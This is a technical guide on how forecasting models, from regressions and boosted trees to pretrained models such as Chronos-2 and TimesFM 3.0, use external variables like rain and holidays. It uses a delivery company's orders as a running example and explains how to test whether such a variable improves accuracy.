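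Irrelevant inputs do the most harm in an ordinary regression, where every input receives a coefficient. About five of every 100 useless inputs will look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. A penalty on large coefficients reduces the harm. Trees leave out an input that never offers the best split, although with many columns and few rows some useless splits will look good. The Temporal Fusion Transformer can give a useless input a very small weight, but never exactly zero. Even sensible inputs can make the forecasts of simple linear networks less accurate. Das and colleagues note that DLinear, a well-known example, leaves out calendar variables because they made its forecasts worse.

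### Separate models and shared models

The company could fit 16 separate models, one per district, or one shared model on all the data. Separate models let every effect differ between districts, but each is fitted to only its own district's few examples. A shared model has more data, but it can assign the same effect to districts that respond differently.

In the 16-district example, the uncertainty in the effect of a rainy day was 0.021 with one district and 0.013 with all 16. But as with pooled holidays, a shared coefficient misses each district's difference from the average. As a rough guide, separate and shared coefficients are equally accurate when those differences have a standard deviation of √(0.021² − 0.013²) = 0.016. If the true rain effects typically differ by more than that, separate coefficients are better, and partial pooling is usually better than either.

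More flexible shared models can learn these differences if their inputs distinguish the districts. In a tree model, a split on distance from the centre followed by a split on rain gives central and outer districts separate rain effects. In the Temporal Fusion Transformer, the static variables feed into the network that sets the input weights, so rain can count for more in one district than in another. When the static variables entered only as ordinary inputs, the error of the high forecast rose by about 2.6% on average.

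Static variables rarely describe everything that makes a district unusual. A network can therefore also learn an embedding, a short list of numbers for each district that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. Zhu and colleagues use one to scale event effects:

scale = exp(v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + …)

Each district has its own v values, and each part of the response to a type of event has its own u values. If a district has v = (0.5, −0.2) and one part of the response has u = (1, 0.5), the sum of the products is 0.4 and that part is 1.49 times the shared one. The model limits the sum to between −2 and 2, so the scale ranges from 0.14 to 7.4. Because the scale is always positive, the model can easily learn that a holiday has a larger effect in the centre. Learning that the same holiday empties an office district and fills a residential one is harder, because no part of the response can change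 sign between districts.

An embedding doesn't help with a new district, because the model has no orders from which to learn it, but static variables can be used from the first day.

### Estimating event effects separately

All the neural networks above can take a holiday as an input, but they then have to learn from a few examples both how demand changes on the holiday and that the change should not carry over into the following week. Alternatively, a forecaster can estimate an event's effect explicitly, remove it from the demand history, and add it back to the forecast for dates when the event is due.

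Loki, which Zhu and colleagues published in November 2026, does this inside one neural network. It describes demand as an underlying level multiplied by an event effect, Y = Y⁰ × exp(S), and makes a forecast in three steps:

X⁰ = X × exp(−S_past)

Ŷ⁰ = B(X⁰, C)

Ŷ = Ŷ⁰ × exp(S_future)

Dividing the event effects out of the demand history X gives X⁰. The forecasting model B, which can be of any kind, takes X⁰ and other inputs C, such as temperature. The last step multiplies the effects of coming events back into the forecast.

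The same function calculates S for the past and the future. For each type of event, it learns an immediate effect and a set of tails that fade before and after the event at different speeds. The effects of simultaneous events add up in S. Loki does not need the true effect sizes as input, because it trains the function and the forecasting model together to reduce the final forecast error. S starts at zero, so training begins with an ordinary forecast.

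Suppose the company normally has 400 orders on a Wednesday and 420 on a Thursday or Friday. Last Thursday was a holiday, last Friday was a bridging day, and there will be a concert next Friday. B repeats the previous week.

| | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's orders | 400 | 311 | 361 |
| Estimated past effect, S | 0 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Adjusted history | 400 | 420 | 420 |
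| Effect of coming events, S | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Forecast with the event steps | 400 | 420 | 464 |
| Forecast without them | 400 | 311 | 361 |

Without the event steps, the forecast is 26% too low on Thursday and 22% too low on Friday. However, the correction is only as accurate as the estimated effect. If the model had estimated the holiday effect at −0.20 instead of −0.30, the adjusted Thursday value would be 380 and next week's forecast would be 10% too low.

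Zhu and colleagues tested the design against the same base model with the same event information supplied as ordinary inputs. They also tested versions that only adjusted the past or only added future effects. The table shows the MAE, scaled by the variation in each dataset.

| Dataset | Base model | Events as inputs | Past adjusted only | Future effect only | Full Loki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
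| Ride-hailing | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.168 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| Beijing taxis | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.118 | 0.180 | 0.113 |
| Supermarket sales | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| Drugstore sales | 0.187 | 0.182 | 0.189 | 0.148 | 0.137 |
| Seoul bikes | 0.335 | 0.325 | 0.315 | 0.327 | 0.324 |

Compared with using events as inputs, estimating the effects separately reduced the error by 25% on the drugstore data and 3% on the ride-hailing data, and made a negligible difference on the bike data. Most of the gain usually came from adding future effects. The taxi data are the exception, but their test period includes only one holiday. The supermarket result comes from a single 28-day period.

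The drugstore figure also overstates Loki's advantage, because its base model made poor use of ordinary event inputs. TiDE, the Temporal Fusion Transformer and a third network, DAG, all did much better with them, and Loki's error was about 12% below the best of those three. In the full comparison with 18 other methods, Loki had the lowest MAE on all five datasets, but its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant on only two.

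Loki doesn't fully prevent past events from distorting later forecasts, either. Zhu and colleagues examined cases where demand had largely returned to normal after an event. Loki still carried the event's effect too far in 14% of the ride-hailing cases, compared with 18% for TiDE and 8% for the Temporal Fusion Transformer. On the drugstore data, the rate was 8% for both Loki and the Temporal Fusion Transformer and 12% for TiDE. A network with ordinary inputs can therefore learn to handle such cases well.

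The method also needs an accurate calendar. When Zhu and colleagues shifted the drugstores' promotions and holidays by one or two days without retraining, the error doubled. Randomly deleting 10% of the events raised it by 22%. On the ride-hailing data, the same changes raised the error by about 1% or less. The researchers did not repeat this test with other models, so it's unclear whether models that take events as ordinary inputs would be less sensitive to calendar errors.

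Prophet's holiday terms are similar in that each holiday has one effect that applies to both the past and the future. The main difference is that Prophet has no step that forecasts from recent demand, so it does not pass on an adjusted history. It also fits each series separately and gives each day in the holiday window its own coefficient, whereas Loki shares a smooth profile across districts and scales it for each one.

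Zhu and colleagues' results understate what Prophet can do with holidays. For every forecast, they refitted it on only the last 7 days of data for taxis and bikes, 28 days for ride-hailing and 364 days for the shops. A 28-day history usually contains no earlier example of the coming holiday. In normal use, Prophet would have several years of data.

### Choosing a model

More complex models are not reliably more accurate. *Time-Series Forecasting for Industrial Demand* (Andersson and Persson, 2025) compared nine methods on monthly orders at a commercial vehicle manufacturer. LightGBM and an automatic ARIMA model, both with external variables, had the lowest average errors, ahead of the neural networks TiDE and the Temporal Fusion Transformer. Monthly data give a neural network few examples to learn from, so the result might change with a larger dataset, such as years of hourly taxi trips.

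The table gives rough starting points.

| Series and history | Explanation needed | Model to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A few series, two or three years of daily data | Effect of each input | Regression with autocorrelated errors |
| A few series, forecasts months ahead | Trend, season and holidays | Prophet |
| A few series, several years of hourly data | Shape of each effect | Additive model with autocorrelated errors |
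| Dozens of series or more, many inputs | Which inputs matter | One shared boosted-tree model |
| Hundreds of series or more, long histories | Little | TiDE or the Temporal Fusion Transformer |
| A new series with a few weeks of data | Little | A shared model with static variables, or a pretrained model |

Separate event effects are worth considering when events are frequent, recur in a similar form and have reliable dates. Promotions at a drugstore chain meet these conditions better than concerts do.

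The delivery company has three years of data for 16 districts, or about 17,500 rows, so one boosted-tree model for all districts is a sensible first choice. A regression with the same inputs is a useful check, because a rain effect with the wrong sign is easy to spot in its coefficients. Loki's first step also works with boosted trees, if the company corrects the past-order columns for holidays before training and keeps the holiday indicator for the days ahead.

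## Giving external variables to pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model can forecast the delivery company's orders without training on the company's data. It applies general patterns, such as trends and weekly cycles, to the order history it receives. Until late 2025, most of these models used only past values of the series they were forecasting. Google's TimesFM 2.5, for example, had no input for rain or holidays.

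### Why early models ignored external variables

Ansari and colleagues, who developed Chronos-2 at Amazon, give two reasons. The first is that external variables differ from task to task. The delivery company has data on rain and holidays, while a drugstore chain has data on promotions and opening days. Developers can't build in a fixed effect for rain, because rain lowers bike rentals but raises demand for taxis. The model has to infer each effect from the history it receives with the forecast request. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model does it without changing its parameters.

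The other reason is a shortage of training data. Public collections consist mostly of single series without matching external variables, so a model has few examples from which to learn their effects. *CITRAS-FM* (2026), which introduces a small pretrained model, deals with this by splitting target series into components and making artificial external variables from them.

*Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories* (2026) describes a workaround for models that accept only one series. A separate model, usually a linear regression, estimates the effects of the external variables and adds them to the forecast. This is easy to set up but has the usual limits of a linear regression.

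### How Chronos-2 combines orders, rain and holidays

Chronos-2, released in October 2025, has about 120 million parameters and accepts external variables directly. Suppose the company has three years of daily data for one district and wants a forecast for the coming week. The last complete day is Sunday, so the forecast starts on Monday. The table shows the end of the history and the first four forecast days.

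| Series | Sat | Sun | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 430 | 410 | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Rain, mm | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Holiday flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rain row contains measurements up to Sunday and the issued weather forecast from Monday. Chronos-2 then works in six steps:

1. **Scaling.** The model subtracts each series' historical mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which shrinks large values much as a logarithm does. In the earlier example of 100 days with one 60 mm storm, 20 mm of rain becomes 1.6 and 60 mm becomes 2.8.
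2. **Masking.** A mask holds 1 for each available value and 0 for each missing one. The model fills the gaps with zeros, but a scaled value of zero also means an average day, so it needs the mask to tell them apart. The mask also separates known-future variables from past-only ones. Next week's rain has a mask of 1, while next week's app visits would have a mask of 0.
3. **Patches.** The model cuts each series into blocks of consecutive days, and a small network turns each block into a list of numbers. With 16-day patches, three years of history become 69 patches and the coming week fits into one.
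4. **Attention along time.** Each patch collects information from other patches of the same series, with more weight on the most relevant ones. This helps the model continue the weekly and yearly patterns in orders.
5. **Attention within the group.** Patches that cover the same dates exchange information across the three series. This can link past holiday flags to the drops in orders on those dates, and it also brings Thursday's flag into the forecast for Thursday. Steps 4 and 5 alternate over many layers.
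6. **Output.** For each day, the model gives 21 values, from a very low forecast to a very high one, and reverses the scaling. If the district averages 400 orders with a standard deviation of 60, a middle value of −1.2 for Thursday becomes 400 + 60 × sinh(−1.2) = 309 orders.

The company decides which series belong to a group. It can give each district its own group, or put several districts together so that the model also shares information between them.

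Chronos-2 learned to use related series entirely from synthetic data. The training program generates artificial series and then links them. For example, it might create series A and B, calculate C = 0.7A − 0.2B, and train the model to forecast C given the future values of A. The coefficients change from one example to the next, so the model has to infer the relationship from the history. Other examples include curved relationships and delayed effects. The real training data include taxi, Uber and bike-rental series, but only as single series without weather.

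### What the fev-bench gains consist of

Chronos-2 gained most on the 42 of fev-bench's 100 tasks that have external variables, where its skill score rose from 40.9% to 47.0%. Its error therefore fell from 59.1% to 53.0% of the baseline's, a reduction of about 10%. The lower score was measured with information sharing between related series also switched off, so some of the gain may come from that sharing.

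The average combines very different inputs. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports individual results for another pretrained model, t0-alpha, on the same tasks with and without external variables.

| Task | Inputs for the forecast period | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| German day-ahead electricity price | Forecasts of electricity load and of solar and wind output | −51% |
| Daily sales at Rossmann drugstores | Promotions, holidays and opening days | −43% |
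| Weekly and monthly Walmart sales (M5) | Prices, calendar events and food-stamp days | Under 2% either way |
| A 15-minute electricity series | Weather | +15% |

The inputs reduced t0-alpha's error on 19 of the 30 tasks with known-future variables and increased it on 11. On average, they raised the skill score by 6.3 points. On the 12 tasks where all the variables were past-only, they raised it by 2.7 points. The model's training data included decoy inputs with no effect on the target, but unhelpful inputs still sometimes affected its forecasts.

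Chronos-2's largest gains in energy and retail also came from the German price task and Rossmann sales. The best results therefore depend heavily on load forecasts and promotions, and the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of a holiday flag. Nine of the 30 known-future tasks forecast electricity prices, solar power or air quality rather than demand. None of the 42 tasks covers taxis or ride-hailing, so a company in those markets can't assume a 10% gain.

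External variables such as opening days can matter a great deal. In an example from an extended version of the Chronos-2 paper, Ansari and colleagues forecast sales at a store that had closed for a long period. Sales data alone did not explain the fall to zero, and the model's forecast range became very wide. With an indicator for opening days, the model kept the range narrow during the closure and predicted that sales would resume on the reopening date.

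The dates and times of the external variables must match those of the series being forecast exactly. When Meyer and colleagues shifted the two inputs in the German price task by 16 hours, the error roughly doubled. A company with hourly data should check that its orders and weather feed use the same time zone.

### TabPFN-TS and TimesFM 3.0

TabPFN-TS forecasts with TabPFN, a model pretrained to fill in missing entries in a table's target column. Each day is a row, much as in the table for boosted trees, but the columns describe the date instead of past orders. They include a running day number, the weekday, the month and automatically detected seasonal cycles, along with any known-future variables. Rows for past days also include the number of orders, which the model predicts for future days.

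TabPFN-TS treats a rainy holiday as a row in a table and compares it with similar rows. In controlled tests, *From Tables to Time* (2025) found that external variables substantially improved the model's forecasts for most types of effect, including short pulses, which resemble holidays. The main exception was a steady upward trend, because the model did not forecast beyond the range of past values. TabPFN-TS also can't use variables known only for the past, such as app visits.

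*TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a design closer to Chronos-2. TimesFM 3.0, which Google released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters and uses patches of 32 time steps. Like Chronos-2, it alternates between attention along time and attention across series. Its attention along time only looks backwards, so a patch of past orders would normally contain nothing about a coming holiday. The model therefore attaches to each patch the future values of variables that are known in advance. This could help it forecast demand on the days just before a holiday.

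Meyer and colleagues compared fev-bench skill scores in September 2026. TimesFM 2.5 is included here as an example of a model that uses only past demand.

| Model | All 100 tasks | 42 tasks with external variables |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | 48.7% | 48.2% |
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| t0-beta | 46.7% | 46.2% |
| TiRex-2 | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 43.1% | 43.3% |
| TabPFN-TS | 41.5% | 42.5% |
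| TimesFM 2.5 | 42.2% | 37.4% |

On the tasks with external variables, TimesFM 3.0 leads Chronos-2 by 1.2 points, which corresponds to about 2% lower error. External variables explain only part of this lead. According to Jain and Sen, TimesFM 3.0 already matches or beats competing models without them. The comparison leaves out newer models that had appeared by October, including t0-gamma, Mistral's Timestral and TabPFN-3.5.

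A high average score doesn't guarantee that external variables will help on a particular dataset. In *TimeWorld* (2026), adding them to TimesFM 3.0 without further training raised its mean absolute error by 5%. Retraining all the model's parameters on the new data made the error 3% lower than without the variables. Retraining only a small part didn't help. The variables in this test were encoded descriptions of actions, which may be harder to use than rainfall or a holiday flag.

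### Holiday names and short histories

Chronos-2 accepts categories such as the type of holiday but doesn't use the meaning of their names, so renaming Easter Monday "holiday A" would change nothing. With a single target, it replaces each category with a number based on past demand in that category. If orders averaged 310 on past Easter Mondays and 480 on past New Year's Days, the model receives numbers that reflect this difference. A holiday that is new to the data has no past average, even if a person could guess its effect from its name. With several targets, the model numbers the categories arbitrarily, and these numbers carry even less information.

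Chronos-2 also does not accept text or static variables such as a district's distance from the city centre. The company could use a language model to convert an event description into a number, such as expected attendance, and supply that to Chronos-2.

Chronos-2 can use at most 8,192 past time steps, which is 22 years of daily data but only 341 days of hourly data. An hourly history is therefore too short to include last year's Christmas, which was 365 days before this year's, or the previous occurrence of an Islamic holiday, about 354 days earlier. A separate hourly flag for Christmas Day would be 0 throughout the history, so the model would have no data on the holiday's effect.

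A flag shared by all holidays avoids this, but it assumes that Christmas resembles the others. The company could also forecast daily totals, since three years of daily history fit easily, and then divide each total into hours. Neither approach solves the shortage of examples for each holiday.

### Tests with artificial series

Researchers can rarely tell from real data whether a model has captured the effect of an external variable, because they don't know the true effect. They do know it for artificial series. *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues, 2026) tests the two models on simple relationships between a target and its external variables. TabPFN-TS captured these relationships better, especially at short lead times, although Chronos-2 scores higher on fev-bench.

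Pretrained models have a larger weakness with past-only variables. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Chronos-2 an exact copy of the target that ran ahead of it in time, so the copy's past values contained the target's future values. A model that used the copy properly could forecast almost perfectly. On random walks, where the target's own past is of little help, the copy reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of a naive forecast. Two other pretrained models, Toto and Moirai, also failed to use such inputs.

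The same weakness appeared in real data from two sites on the Delaware River, where changes upstream reach the lower site about 14 hours later. Adding the upstream data cut the error of a small linear network with 840 parameters by 24%, but Chronos-2's by only 6%. The two models then had almost the same error, because Chronos-2 had been much more accurate without the upstream data.

For the delivery company, this matters mostly for inputs such as app visits. If visits rise and fall two hours before orders do, the company can shift the visits series forward by two hours. The latest visits then become known values for the next two hours of orders, a form that Chronos-2 is better at using. Rain forecasts and holidays already have future values.

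Rain heavier than any in the history is a problem for pretrained models too. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) contains 37,665 tasks built from simulations of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each history contains events that change the external variables, and the model has to forecast the response to one more event. The values in that event either repeat earlier ones or fall outside their range. The table shows the improvement over a forecast that repeats the last observed value.

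| Model | Values seen before | Values outside the past range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| TS-ICL | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| TimesFM 3.0 | About 75% | About 42% |
| XGBoost, untuned | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression, untuned | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Every model became much less accurate outside the range of values it had been given. The two lowest rows show deliberately simple models that use only the external variables at each time step, so a well-built regression or tree model would probably do better. Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose language model that received the numbers as text, was the most accurate but took more than four minutes per series, compared with less than half a second for TimesFM 3.0.

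Chronos-2's improvement on values outside the past range rose from 6% with one event in the history to 35% with 64. The models did worse when several variables moved beyond their past range together, as rain and wind might in a severe storm. Capping rainfall at the highest past value, as suggested for other models, is therefore sensible here too.

### Explaining load forecasts in Baden-Württemberg

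*Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS use weather and holidays sensibly. The two models forecast hourly electricity demand in the German state of Baden-Württemberg for the next 24 hours, over a test year from October 2024 to September 2025. The external variables were temperature, sunshine and a single flag for Sundays and public holidays. The study compared the models with a Transformer, a type of neural network, trained on the region's own data.

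| Model | MAE without external variables | MAE with external variables |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 214.0 MW | 156.2 MW |
| TabPFN-TS | 238.1 MW | 163.2 MW |
| Transformer, 1 year of training data | – | 213.4 MW |
| Transformer, 8.75 years of training data | – | 150.2 MW |

The external variables cut the error by 27% for Chronos-2 and by 31% for TabPFN-TS. With these variables, both models clearly beat the Transformer trained on one year of data and came close to the one trained on almost nine years. But the tests used reconstructed past weather instead of weather forecasts, so the gains would probably be smaller in daily use.

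To explain the forecasts, Hertel and colleagues calculated Shapley values, which divide a forecast among its inputs. For example, a model might have only two inputs, temperature and a holiday flag. If adding the flag lowers a forecast by 1.0 GW without temperature data and by 0.8 GW with it, the flag's Shapley value is the average, −0.9 GW. The study used seven inputs (the three external variables and four periods of past demand) and ran the model with all 128 combinations of them. Most models need substitute values for a missing input, but these two models can run without it.

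The variables changed the forecasts in the expected directions. The holiday flag lowered forecasts on holidays and raised them on the following workday, which helped the models avoid carrying the holiday drop forward. On cold days, a fall in temperature from the day before raised the forecast, which is consistent with electric heating. Less sunshine also raised it, because rooftop solar panels then supply less of the electricity a building uses.

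Past demand accounted for 89% of the total Shapley values in Chronos-2, and the holiday flag, temperature and sunshine together accounted for 11%. These external variables could still lower the error by 27% because they mattered most on particular days, such as those next to a holiday or with a sudden change in the weather.

Both models still forecast poorly on several days close to holidays, including 4 October, 23 December, 7 January and 20 June. The flag did not mark bridging days, which included 4 October and 20 June. Hertel and colleagues suggest adding inputs for long weekends and school holidays.

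## Testing whether an external variable helps

Only a test can show whether an additional variable, such as one for long weekends, improves a forecast. In this test, which researchers call an ablation, the forecaster predicts the same past days with and without the variable and compares the errors.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the delivery company wants to know whether rain data would improve its order forecasts. It can proceed as follows:

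1. Choose a baseline model that already includes recent orders, the day of the week, the season and public holidays.
2. Make a second version that adds all the rain inputs and nothing else.
3. Go back to a past issue time, such as 18:00 on Monday, 6 January 2025. Fit both versions using only the data available then, and forecast the next day.
4. Move forward one day and repeat, for at least a year.
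5. Compare the errors of the two versions on all days, and separately on days with rain in the weather forecast.

The rain inputs are added to the model as a group because they overlap. If the model has both total daily rainfall and the number of hours with rain, removing either one may change almost nothing, because the other contains most of the same information.

The versions with and without the variable have to be the same kind of model and be tuned with equal effort. Some published forecasting models include the date and time as inputs and others don't, so comparing them mixes the effect of the inputs with the effect of the design. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) separates the two by adding these inputs to models that lacked them and removing them from models that had them.

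Steps 3 and 4 are called rolling-origin evaluation. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that forecasts from a single issue time may reflect patterns specific to that period, such as the Christmas season. The company should refit the model as often in the test as it would in daily use, which could be every night for a regression and once a month for a slow neural network.

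Issuing forecasts every day also helps separate the effect of lead time from that of the day of the week. In the Erbil household study, Neupane issued every forecast on a Sunday, so lead times of 5, 12, 19 and 26 days always fell on a Friday. Errors peaked at those lead times because Friday, the main weekend day there, is harder to predict.

### Scoring the affected days separately

A large improvement on a few days may barely change the overall error. Suppose holidays make up 3% of days and average as many orders per day as other days. If a new holiday input cuts the WAPE on holidays from 30% to 20%, while the WAPE on other days stays at 10%, the overall WAPE falls only from 10.6% to 10.3%.

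| | Without the input | With the input |
|---|---|---|
| Holidays, 3% of orders | 30% | 20% |
| Other days, 97% of orders | 10% | 10% |
| All days | 10.6% | 10.3% |

The holiday error falls by a third, but the overall error falls by only 3%. If the new input also raised the error on other days from 10% to 10.3%, the overall improvement would disappear. The company can report the errors for holidays and other days separately, or give holidays more weight in the overall error. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a Walmart sales forecasting competition that gave weeks with a holiday five times the weight of other weeks. With that weighting, the new input in this example would reduce the overall error from 12.7% to 11.3%.

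The company has to choose the affected days using information it had when it issued the forecast, such as the holiday calendar or the rain forecast. It should not pick the days that turned out to have the most orders, because that favours a model that always forecasts too many. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with simulated data. The best possible forecast had an MAE of 0.64, and a forecast that was always 2.5 too high had an MAE of 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecast looked better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35.

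Choosing days by measured rain is less harmful, but it leaves out the days when rain was forecast and didn't fall, which should also be in the comparison.

### Two reference runs

Two more runs help explain the result. The first gives the model perfect future values, such as measured rainfall, to show how much a better weather forecast could add, as in the comparison for the Fukui summit park. This upper limit is only approximate, because a rain gauge may be far from the customers and an issued forecast can do better by chance.

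The second run shuffles the rain values between dates in the same month and refits the model. The shuffled values still show that November is wetter than June, but they no longer match the weather on each day. If the model improves anyway, the gain comes from something other than daily rain. The table shows invented results in which a fifth of all orders fall on days with rain in the forecast.

| Rain input | WAPE, all days | WAPE, days with rain forecast |
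|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Issued forecast | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Measured rain | 8.6% | 12.0% |
| Shuffled between dates | 9.1% | 14.1% |

Here the issued forecast provides 75% of the possible gain on rainy days, and the shuffled values provide none. When shuffling, the company should move all the weather columns for a day together so that rain and temperature still match.

Even shuffled values of an external variable can sometimes improve a forecast. When Meyer and colleagues shuffled the load and generation forecasts in their German electricity price task, t0-alpha was still more accurate than with no external variables, because the shuffled values contained information about the general level. The gain from real values over shuffled ones therefore measures the benefit of daily information better than the gain over using no external variables.

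The company can also repeat the shuffling 20 times with different random orders. If rain had no effect, the real order would give the lowest of the 21 errors only about 5% of the time.

### Checking whether the difference could be chance

Even a useless variable will lower the error in about half of all tests. The Diebold–Mariano test compares the average improvement with how much it varies from day to day. For each day, the company subtracts the absolute error with rain data from the absolute error without it. The result, d, is positive when rain data helped. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives the test statistic as:

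DM = average d / √((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) / n)

Here n is the number of days, h is the number of steps ahead, γ₀ is the variance of d, and γ₁ is the covariance between values of d one day apart. The covariances matter because some of the same unforeseen events affect neighbouring forecasts. If two forecasts are equally accurate, DM falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

Suppose rain data improved the forecast by an average of 0.8 orders a day over 365 days, and the daily improvement d had a standard deviation of 6. Tuesday is two days after the last complete day of orders, so the horizon h is 2. If neighbouring values of d have a correlation of 0.3, the DM statistic is 0.8 / √(36 × 1.6 / 365) = 2.0, which is just significant. Ignoring the correlation would give 2.5, which overstates the evidence.

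A common correction for short tests multiplies DM by √((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n). This makes almost no difference with 365 days, but for a forecast seven days ahead tested on 57 days it lowers DM by 11%. Long-lasting correlation is a more serious problem. Coroneo and Iacone (2024) showed in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* that it makes real differences harder to detect and, beyond a certain point, produces false positives.

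Block resampling is an alternative that gives a range for the improvement:

1. Divide the test period into blocks of seven consecutive days.
2. Draw blocks at random, allowing repeats, until they add up to the original number of days.
3. Calculate the average improvement in this new sample.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Keeping whole weeks together preserves most of the correlation between neighbouring days. Each day's errors from both versions must also stay together, as must those from all 16 districts, because the districts share the same weather. In *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, Alfalah (2026) used overlapping seven-day blocks to compare electricity forecasts and found that block lengths from one to 28 days gave almost the same ranges.

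Neither method can make up for a lack of holidays in the test period. A non-significant result doesn't show that the variable is useless. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), even 966 test days were too few to distinguish two sets of stock-index forecasts from a rule that repeated the last value.

### Electricity use in a university building

Vasulkar and colleagues' study of the Delft university building is a real example of gains and losses in accuracy that cancel out. The table shows the MAE of TimesFM 3.0 in kWh, with and without the 30 added inputs. The weekend values are calculated from the other published figures.

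| | Days | Without added inputs | With added inputs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 11 | 34.40 | 24.76 | −28% |
| Workdays | 34 | 16.65 | 18.85 | +13% |
| Weekends | 12 | 16.3 | 18.8 | +15% |
| All days | 57 | 20.01 | 19.97 | −0.2% |

The overall error barely changed because holidays made up 11 of the 57 test days, or 19%. At that share, the lower error on holidays offsets the higher error on other days. In a building with holidays on only 3% of days, the same changes would raise the overall MAE from 17.1 to 19.0 kWh.

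Since holiday dates are known in advance, the building's operator could use the added inputs only on holidays. That would have given an overall MAE of about 18.2 kWh, 9% below either version. But the idea comes from the test results, so the operator would need to check it on new holidays.

The evidence for the holiday gain is also limited because it comes from only eleven holidays, and days from the same break are not independent examples. A longer replay in the study covers 115 holidays, but it includes only the version with the added inputs, so it can't show what they contributed.

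Across all days, resampling gave a range from a 2.7 kWh improvement to a 2.1 kWh worsening. The true range is probably wider, because the researchers resampled single days, which ignores any correlation between successive days. In the 90 days before the test, which they used to choose the settings, the version without added inputs was slightly better, with an MAE of 19.37 kWh against 19.98.

The same study shows how a weak baseline exaggerates a gain. Adding nearly the same inputs to Prophet cut its MAE by 18%, from 30.22 to 24.91 kWh, but it was still less accurate than TimesFM with none of them. Two of the added inputs were electricity use one day and one week earlier, which Prophet otherwise doesn't use directly, so part of its gain may have come from past demand. Researchers who tested only Prophet could easily have credited the whole improvement to the weather and the calendar.

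### Household electricity in Erbil

Neupane's Erbil study shows how bad data can make a test meaningless. Using recorded weather as an input made all seven methods less accurate. The study tested forecasts issued at 48 times over almost a year. The table shows errors for the first seven days ahead. Each is the MAE divided by the average error that repeating the value from a week earlier gave before the test period.

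| Method | Without weather | With weather | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.698 | 0.701 | +0.4% |
| Average of several models | 0.674 | 0.679 | +0.7% |
| DeepAR | 0.702 | 0.713 | +1.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.688 | 0.701 | +1.9% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.673 | 0.689 | +2.4% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.722 | 0.781 | +8.2% |
| N-HiTS | 0.691 | 0.770 | +11.4% |

Neupane had intended the comparison to give an upper limit on how much weather data could help, because the models received the recorded weather for the days they were forecasting.

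The weather file stores daily mean temperatures to at least eight decimal places, so two real days should almost never match exactly. Yet values repeat on nearly every date in three separate blocks of about a year each, compared with only 3 to 5% of dates in the years between. Neupane suspects that all three blocks are copies of one year, but couldn't confirm this with the owners of the data.

The last block covers almost the whole test period, so the models probably received another year's weather. The two neural networks with the largest losses may have relied on it most. Neupane planned to score the days with sound weather data separately, but only one date in the seven-day forecasts passed the check, so it is still unclear how useful weather data is for these homes.

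At the start of December 2024, household electricity use changed abruptly as the heating season began. The average model's error more than doubled from one weekly forecast to the next, and the models with temperature data missed the change too. A run with shuffled weather data could have revealed the problem earlier, because forecasts should be more accurate with real weather data than with shuffled data.

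### Faults that distort the result

Copied data is one of several faults that can make a variable look better or worse than it is.

| Fault | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Future weather in the inputs | Accuracy barely falls at longer lead times | Compare each value's publication time with the issue time |
| Wrong time zone | Accuracy improves when the variable moves by an hour or more | Try several shifts; zero should be best |
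| Misdated holidays | Forecast too high on one day and too low on the next | Compare the dates with an official calendar |
| Repeated data | Exact matches between distant dates | Count repeated values |
| Weak baseline | The gain shrinks after adding past demand or a yearly pattern | Compare the baseline with last week's values |

The most extreme leak is an input that contains the target. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 the future values of a random series as an external variable, its forecasts of that series became almost perfect. The delivery company could make this mistake by including the number of couriers who worked each day, which depends on that day's orders. A near-perfect forecast of something as variable as meal orders is a reason to look for an error.

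Preparing the data can also cause leaks. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it into training and test periods, because the training data then contain information from the test period. Cutting the series into overlapping windows before the split causes a similar problem. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) measures the effect by running the same test with and without the leak and comparing the RMSE.

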